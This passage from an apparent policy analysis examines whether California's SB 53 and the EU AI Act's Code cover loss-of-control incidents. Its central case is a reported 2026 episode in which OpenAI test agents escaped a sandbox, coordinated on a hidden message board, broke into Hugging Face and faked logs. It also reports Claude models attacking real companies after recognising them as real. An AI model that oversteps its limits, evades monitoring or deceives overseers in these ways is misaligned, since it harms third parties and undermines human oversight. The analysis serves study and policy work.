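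The gap between the best practices and the median was widest for governance, where they scored 75% and 20%. For risk analysis, the best practices together scored only 39%. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries but still have to develop ways to analyse the risks of frontier AI. If so, a duty to appoint a risk officer would produce results sooner than a duty to estimate the probability of losing control of a model.

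### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's risk reports contain the most detailed public case by any developer about loss of control. They cover the company's models together, whereas a system card covers a single release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the period to July 15 and assesses misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". It also rated automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because the models now scored so well on the best tests that the results no longer distinguished between them.

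The argument about misalignment has eight main claims. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they would struggle to do much harm unnoticed. It then considers known misalignment and misalignment it may have missed. The later claims concern what would happen if a model misbehaved and whether the company's monitoring would probably catch it. An appendix describes that monitoring and the measures that can block an agent's actions: security for model weights, sandboxes, reviews of code changes, and classifiers for internal use.

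Anthropic's conclusion that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely" to have escaped its notice involves considerable judgement. It cites four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each line alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion if they are fairly independent. But if current and earlier models can both recognise tests and behave better in them, at least two of the four lines would be weakened for the same reason.

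Anthropic also published Claude's short review of the assessment, but Claude was the model whose trustworthiness was in question, so METR's review carries more weight. In that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

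If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot do much harm yet, a company could receive a low-risk rating after spending very little on safeguards against loss of control. The rating would also no longer hold as the models improved, however well the company had tested the old ones.

The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. METR had much better access two weeks later for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It saw a private version of the report and extensive other data, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated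 research by July. It had been harsher about the equivalent section in February. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

None of these reviews could have relied on a framework alone. The compliance framework shows that Anthropic has a tier for sabotage, but METR needed the underlying evidence to judge whether a model had reached it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can verify much yet. She argues that companies do not make standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

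Documented safeguards against misuse can fail too. They may be easier to check than a model's intentions, but someone still has to check them everywhere the model runs. The August report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons had not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this is more serious than the new misalignment rating. Anyone could have found the gap by typing a forbidden question into the contractors' version, but nobody at the company noticed for eleven months. SB 53 was in force for the last part of that period.

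### What page counts and test counts leave out

The August report gives more space to loss of control than to misuse. The section on misalignment takes up at least 67 of the 186 pages, or 36%, not counting the section on automated research. In about 17 of those pages, Anthropic argues that models are unlikely to be dangerously misaligned, and in roughly as many it describes how it would catch or stop one that was. A reader could conclude that Anthropic now puts more effort into loss of control than into biological weapons.

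The length of a section in a model report is a poor guide to how much the company spends on that risk, because length mostly reflects how hard the point is to argue. A company can describe a filter and its error rate in a few pages, but it needs dozens to argue that a model has no hidden goals. If researchers invented a reliable test for deception, the section on misalignment would get shorter, even though the company might be spending more than ever on running the test.

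Counting outside assessments has a similar problem. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR carried out at least six assessments on sabotage, monitoring or automated research at Anthropic, including those in its own list of publications. But METR concentrates on agents, so this count doesn't show how many biologists tested the same models. People who test for bioweapons knowledge also have good reason to publish less of their findings.

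The number of evaluations is also a poor guide to their cost. After its agents gained access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts and a second of about 481 million, from which Claude reviewed 9.2 million in more detail. Each scan would count as one evaluation, although the second covered more than 3,000 times as many transcripts as the first. A multiple-choice virology quiz that a computer can mark in minutes would also count as one.

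The number of evaluations a developer reports can fall for reasons unrelated to its priorities. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic did not carry out a comprehensive capability assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model was not "notably more capable" than earlier ones. The company relied on automated tests and comparisons with earlier models. Anyone counting evaluations from one release to the next would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had reduced its effort, when it had only decided not to repeat earlier work. Counting by category can also mislead. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5 covered its three tracked categories, two of which concern misuse, so a count by category would miss tests of deception reported elsewhere.

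Spending figures would have to come from records that companies keep private. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, review its governance records, and interview its staff. They place the best current outside assessments at the first of four levels of assurance, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider the top two not yet achievable.

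## The 2026 AI agent break-ins and the duty to report incidents

Governments, like auditors, depend heavily on what companies tell them, so the EU Code and the state laws require developers to report certain incidents. The first serious test of those duties came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. If the rules required developers to report misuse but not equally damaging losses of control, that would support the claim that regulation favours work on misuse.

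### How the agents got into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never intended to release could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and it kept the models in a sandbox without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied the sandbox with software, and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. They then used login details they found exposed online and further flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its dataset-processing units and download four private code repositories.

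OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. If the test is whether a person intended the harm, the attack counts as loss of control.

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13, according to a Politico report quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on the incident. The agents left messages for one another on an improvised board inside OpenAI's network. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack.

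Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew by then that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own model four days later, when the two companies compared stolen login details.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 to 26 | Agents in training start leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet. An internal OpenAI team notices both around the end of this period. |
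| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about the hacking test. On-call staff advise that OpenAI need not stop it. |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal server, and takes it offline. |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
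| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role. |

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". A week later, the company added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. The independent review by METR and Redwood Research covered only June 26 to July 13, so almost everything the public knows about what happened in May comes from OpenAI. According to Mission Local, the reviewers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it investigated and fixed the problem.

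### What Anthropic found in its records

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records, and by the next day it had found three break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In each case, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional target, and its instructions stated that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, so it did not have to break out of the test environment to get online.

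Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or other production data. It continued the attack after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour, and then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems. The third model, an internal prototype, broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

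Anthropic told the affected organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30. The two it had reached by then had not noticed anything, so these attacks might have stayed unknown without the search. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was part of a simulation. Anthropic later reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more readily that it might cause harm, but it mostly kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way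 lets it continue. This change would matter under any law that requires reports of "loss of control", because a company that had to decide within 15 days might have concluded in good faith that no loss of control had occurred.

### The four categories in the state laws

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require an injury, a death or harm on a catastrophic scale, and no one has reported any such harm from the break-ins. That leaves the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined its requirements in the days after OpenAI's announcement and found each of them uncertain.

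The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena considered this arguable, because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the agents may just have used every means available, and in July there was no public evidence that they had tried to hide what they were doing. Such evidence appeared in late August when, according to Mission Local, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is much closer to the ordinary meaning of deception than finding a way onto the internet.

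The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the statute's wording supports them. The act excludes a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking.

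The last requirement is that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena expect to be the hardest to meet. Little money was lost, nobody was hurt, and much more would have had to happen to cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and as a "critical shift in the security landscape", which a state lawyer could cite against the company. The act does not specify a baseline for the increase in risk, however, so OpenAI could reply that its models were just as dangerous before the incident.

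Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, also think the event probably falls below the reporting thresholds of all three states. If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, they would have shortened the reporting deadline, but they use the same four categories, so OpenAI probably still would not have had to report.

California took the same view. At the legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". His office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke before METR's evidence about the logs became public, so he may have been judging a weaker case for deception than exists now. The deception category may also have received little attention,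 since the Assembly's background paper for the hearing summarises the reporting duty as covering death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits deception.

Anthropic's incidents are an easier case. Nobody was hurt, the models did not copy themselves to outside systems, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. A developer can therefore discover that its models broke into several other organisations and have no duty to report it to California.

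A report to the state would have told the public little. The California Legislature exempted critical safety incident reports from public-records requests, and Arnold and Llerena note that the act requires these reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary. By contrast, OpenAI's voluntary report is more than 30 pages long.

### The Code's deadlines

The EU Code is much easier to apply. Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for a first report to the AI Office according to what the model helped to cause:

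| Deadline | What the model's involvement led to |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights |
| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights |

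The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonably likely suspicion is enough. The duty applies even if nobody was hurt and there is no proof that the model deceived anyone. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, so its report would have been due by July 25. Anthropic found its first three incidents by July 24, so its reports would have been due by July 29, a day before it told the public. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

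The Code does not define a "serious" breach. The attack on Hugging Face surely qualifies, and a malicious package that 15 systems installed probably does too, but a single login to an exposed account might not.

The deadline might have come earlier. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of one of its servers. If a breach of the developer's own network counts, and if this one was serious, the five days to report it ended on July 10, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. A report that week might not have prevented the attack, especially since OpenAI's incident response leaders did not yet understand what the agents were doing. But preparing one could have led someone to ask what the agents were doing.

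It is not certain that the duty to report applied. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that its prototype was never going on the market. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and an attack on a working company is hard to describe as laboratory testing. The Commission's inquiries may settle the question.

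Companies that have not signed the Code could also argue that a break-in is not reportable if it caused none of the harms in the Act's own definition of a serious incident. That definition covers harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Meta, which has not signed, also disclosed that its agents had gained access to outside systems, and it could make this argument.

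Reports under the Code are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed one. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but gave no further detail.

### The same damage with a criminal in charge

A hypothetical attack by people can help show whether these gaps are specific to loss of control. In this case, a gang pays for access to a released model, gets past its refusals with a jailbreak and uses it to break into Hugging Face. The gang runs code on the same 41 units and copies the same four repositories, and again nobody is hurt.

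California would not require a report. The gang has not stolen the model's weights, and the damage is far from catastrophic. The deception category does not apply either, because it requires the model to have deceived the developer, and here the gang did. Whether California required a report was at least arguable in the case of OpenAI's agents. Under the Code, the developer would have to report within five days of suspecting that its model was involved.

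The next table makes the harm progressively worse. It assumes that the gang approves each step of its attacks.

| Case | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Agents under test break into a company, and nobody is hurt | Probably no report, though the deception category is arguable | 5 days, if the Act covers the test |
| A gang uses a released model to do the same damage | No report | 5 days |
| Agents under test break into a hospital, and one patient is injured | 15 days, if the state accepts that this was loss of control | 5 days, if the Act covers the test |
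| A gang attacks the same hospital, and one patient is injured | No report | 5 days |
| A gang attacks the same hospital, and 60 patients die | Probably no report | 5 days |

If an attack on a hospital caused serious and irreversible disruption, the Code's deadline would fall to two days. The last row for California follows from the state's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks only when no human meaningfully supervises them.

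California's gap therefore has little to do with loss of control as such, because the state requires reports of hardly any incidents short of mass harm. Where its rules treat the two risks differently, they require reports of loss of control at a lower level of harm than misuse. An incident must be reported if a model acting alone injures one person, but may not have to be reported even if a model directed by a human hacker kills 60.

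The Code treats the two attacks alike, but the Act's exclusion for testing may apply to only one of them. If it covers accidents like OpenAI's, European officials would hear about most serious cyber misuse, which usually follows release, but miss some of the most informative losses of control. Reporting would then cover misuse more fully than loss of control, because of the Act's scope and not the Code's deadlines.

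Both duties also depend on the developer finding out about the incident. A victim of the gang would see an attack but might not know whose model was used, and the developer might never connect the attack to one customer among millions. When the developer's own agents cause the incident, it has a complete record of what happened but still has to read it. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in.

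### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws make a developer decide whether an event involved deception or increased catastrophic risk before it has to report anything. They argue that a report should help answer those questions. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. More generally, they would base the duty to report on how much officials could learn from an event, for example because it was unexpected, revealed advanced ability in biology or hacking, or exposed a security failure. The gang's attack would probably be reportable under that approach too.

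They also want officials to be able to ask follow-up questions. After the Hugging Face attack, outsiders wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the agents' instructions had pushed them toward cheating, and how long OpenAI took to notice. None of the three state laws requires a developer to answer such questions. Covino and colleagues recommend a standard procedure for reporting incidents with internal models, and a common standard for reporting the risks of such models before anything goes wrong. No federal rule requires either, although the California Legislature allowed the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

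One objection to a broad reporting duty is that it would produce more reports than regulators could review. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. If each attempt counted as an incident, a single developer could generate thousands of reports a month, and regulators could easily miss one about another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena would require urgent reports only for a small number of severe events and let companies combine the rest in periodic reports. In an emergency, they suggest that the company send a short notice first and provide the details once it has contained the problem.

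A broader duty could also strengthen companies' existing incentive not to look for incidents. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily and now has four embarrassing incidents on record, while a competitor that never looked has none. Arnold and Llerena would set a minimum standard for checks, so that a company could not avoid reporting by checking less. They would also allow anonymised reports. This approach seems right, but it requires an agency that can tell a thorough search from a superficial one.

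California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The bill's text partly supports him. It would have required companies to report autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of a developer's controls, even without deception or actual harm. But it applied only to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about risk as it can under SB 53.

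### OpenAI's request and the charge of a moat

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company had opposed Wiener's first bill and did not support SB 53, his second, until the governor had signed it. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks on August 3.

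OpenAI wants the act to cover models that are still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information, and strengthen protection against models that get around the developer's own internal security. Monitoring would also help with reporting deadlines that start only when an incident is discovered.

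This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and, most likely, all of Anthropic's incidents. It would not cover a model that falsified its own safety tests without touching anyone else's systems, which may be the more dangerous behaviour in the long run. It also would not cover the gang, because the gang uses a released model. OpenAI's amendment would therefore add to the duties on loss of control but not to those on misuse.

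In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says that OpenAI's request for more regulation could create a "moat" around established companies. Newer competitors would have to pay for staff, monitoring technology and internal committees. He thinks the protections may be necessary even if they have this effect. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom that early-stage teams often cannot absorb such costs.

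The charge is weaker under SB 53's present thresholds, since few start-ups can afford to train a model large enough to fall under the act. It would be much stronger if California replaced the computing threshold with one based on a model's capabilities, as some propose, because a small company with a capable agent might then need the same monitoring as OpenAI.

OpenAI told Fortune that tighter security for training and testing had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, according to The Next Web. This was a large shift of effort toward managing loss-of-control risk, and it followed an incident that probably triggered no reporting duty in California. Embarrassment, fear of another attack and the prospect of new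 laws may all have contributed to the shift, but the existing duty to report almost certainly did not.

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

Governor Newsom responded on September 18 with Executive Order N-9-26. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the "kill switch". According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), it told state agencies to develop recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors who work inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were due by November 16.

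It also told agencies to carry out SB 813 and AB 1405, the two new laws on auditors, faster. The criteria for approving auditors under SB 813 are due by May 2027, and AB 1405's registry starts in 2029. But Moses notes that neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

The Governor of California released the recommendations on November 18, two days late. They include broader incident reporting, but the announcement does not specify which events companies would have to report. If California only removed the injury requirement from its loss-of-control category, OpenAI would have to report another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but the developer whose model the gang used still would not have to report that kind of misuse. A category for serious cybersecurity breaches, like the Code's, would cover both.

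The order could not change SB 53, so the recommendations need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California bills normally take effect the January after they pass, as Moses notes. Developers' duty to report would probably not widen before January 2028 unless two thirds of the legislature votes to treat the matter as urgent.

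## The first enforcement steps and accusations of breach

While California considers a wider reporting duty, the European Union has started to question the companies behind the break-ins. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025, but Tech Policy Press notes that the Commission could not investigate companies, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026. Companies have more reason to spend money on duties that officials enforce, so the first cases could show whether the threat of enforcement is greater for misuse or for loss of control.

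### The Commission's powers

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, usually starts with a request for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that companies must answer a formal request. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order a company to take specific measures, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market.

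The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million, roughly 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how evaluations work. Officials can demand a model's source code and weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while they interact with it. They can also make the company switch off any logs that would record what they do.

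These provisions could be especially useful for testing for loss-of-control risk. Officials who can change a model's internal state could try to suppress its awareness of being tested and see whether it then behaves worse. Keeping the tests hidden from the company also prevents it from training its next model to pass them.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation, but it must consider whether they have had a contract with the developer or any other developer in at least the previous twelve months. This rule is sensible but may be awkward to apply to loss-of-control evaluations, because few people can run them and some of the best known, including METR's staff, have recently worked inside the companies. The Commission can also directly appoint members of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

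When there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding of a breach, even before it opens formal proceedings. This is the closest European equivalent to the US letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June. Fines take longer. A company has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended. It could therefore fine a company in 2031 for inadequate tests in late 2026.

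### What the AI Office asked

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the requests to Euractiv that week. The Commission asked companies how they keep "humans or AI" from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

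Preventing theft addresses both loss of control and misuse, and outside evaluation can address either. Monitoring customers' use mainly addresses misuse, although it could also reveal an agent that misbehaves unprompted. The August questions therefore gave companies little reason to favour loss of control over misuse, even though they came only a month after the break-ins became public.

By October, the Commission was asking more about loss of control. On October 9, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission had called the meeting specifically to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor new models, and models that improve themselves.

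Virkkunen also confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these documents insufficient.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. To answer these questions well, a company needs people who can read agents' records and test its monitoring, not a better filter for biology questions.

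As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore not ordered an evaluation of either company's models, restricted a model or fined either company. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings as early as December but said the decision could slip to January. Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found a breach.

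It is also unclear how far the Commission is prepared to go. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, but the experts who chaired the Code's drafting wanted 100 in the safety unit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Another member, Michael McNamara, told Euronews (2026) that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

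The Future Society and two other organisations have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. According to Uuk, their open letter also calls for officials to verify companies' claims about evaluation results and use of computing power. If officials broke down the computing figures by risk, they could begin to measure how companies divide their effort.

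### Models still under test

The Commission may not have the legal power to act on the break-ins. The AI Act's exemption for research and testing lasts until a company places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such research and testing. He also calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting the agent into service (quoted by Bot Mutiny).

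Virkkunen takes the opposite view. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that she told an interviewer the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of these models. Article 55 gives her some support, because it requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. A company might therefore breach the Act by releasing a model without having properly assessed what could go wrong during development. Stanciuc relays a similar theory from Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

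A Commission official, speaking anonymously, said "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why officials want the power, but it doesn't identify a provision of the Act that grants it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase more naturally describes a planned trial outside the laboratory than an accident. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that in many cases the Act does not account for how AI research works. As the title warns, the Act can apply to research, so a laboratory cannot safely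 assume that the exemptions protect everything it does.

OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Next Web calls its flagship, before the attack, and this helps the Commission. If Sol was already available in the EU by then, an exemption for work before a model reaches the market is unlikely to cover it, though OpenAI could argue that it was testing Sol only to develop a successor. The Commission would probably find it harder to bring a case over the unreleased prototype alone.

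The table applies the three readings to some simple cases.

| Case | Only released models | Escapes that affect the EU market | Whole life cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model secretly disables its monitor, with no effect outside the company | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| An unreleased model escapes a test and attacks a company in the EU | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| A spy steals an unreleased model's weights | Exempt | Possibly covered, if someone then uses them in the EU | Covered |
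| A gang uses a released model to attack a company in the EU | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The narrowest reading would weaken duties on loss of control much more than duties on misuse. Nearly all misuse happens after release, when the Act clearly applies, but a model can evade its developer's control during months of internal use beforehand. Under this reading, a developer could cut its internal monitoring during those months without risking an EU fine, but would still have to maintain its filters for customers.

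Under the narrow reading, the Act would still cover loss of control. A company would have to assess the risk before release, keep its safeguards in place afterwards, and explain its assessment to the AI Office in a model report. The gap would be in the period when a company knows least about a new model.

The anonymous official's reading would close part of that gap, but enforcement would depend heavily on luck. Suppose two companies run the same hacking test in equally weak sandboxes. The first company's agents reach a European company's servers, while an unrelated network fault stops the second company's agents. The Commission could act only against the first company, although both took the same risk. Companies would have some reason to prevent escapes, but less reason to look for sabotage that stays inside their own networks.

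It is still reasonable to argue that tests should be exempt, because fines could discourage the evaluations that regulators want. OpenAI was trying to find out how dangerous its models were, and a company that never ran such a test would have had no escape to account for. The Commission could reduce this problem by enforcing containment rules without penalising companies for worrying test results.

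### The GPT-5.3-Codex accusation

The first prominent accusation under California's SB 53 also concerned loss of control. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and classified it as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of releasing it without safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required, a commitment that SB 53 makes enforceable. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* describes these safeguards as measures to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

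OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.3-Codex and found that it lacked this autonomy. But the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode objected that OpenAI was blaming unclear criteria instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan or updated it before the release.

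OpenAI's interpretation makes sense as risk management, because a model that can find a software flaw but loses track of its task after twenty minutes is less likely to carry out a long sabotage campaign. But if the framework promised the safeguards for any model at the "High" level, that reasoning would not settle the legal question. An attorney general would have to compare the exact promise with what OpenAI did.

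The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI safety, but declined to confirm or deny an investigation. If it found a violation, the maximum fine of $1 million would matter much less to OpenAI than the precedent.

The case fits the claim about misuse in one respect, since OpenAI had several safeguards against misuse in place for the same model, and the disputed safeguards were the ones against misalignment. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI withheld full access through its developer interface, limited high-risk security work to vetted professionals and sent some suspicious requests to a weaker model. However, if OpenAI was right about the model's autonomy, it simply focused on the danger it saw.

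The dispute could also lead companies to promise less. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 does not tie specific safeguards to specific tiers, so a critic would find it harder to base the same accusation on it. There is no evidence that the accusation led OpenAI to write the framework that way.

### Comparing the threats

Companies also face action under laws that are not specific to frontier AI. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

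The clearest official action over misuse safeguards remains the US export controls of June, which followed concerns about jailbreaks.

| Action in 2026 | Legal basis | Main risk | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex, February | SB 53 | Loss of control | OpenAI disputed it; the attorney general's office neither confirmed nor denied an investigation |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models, June | Probably US export control law | Misuse | Controls lasted 18 days, and Anthropic took the models offline |
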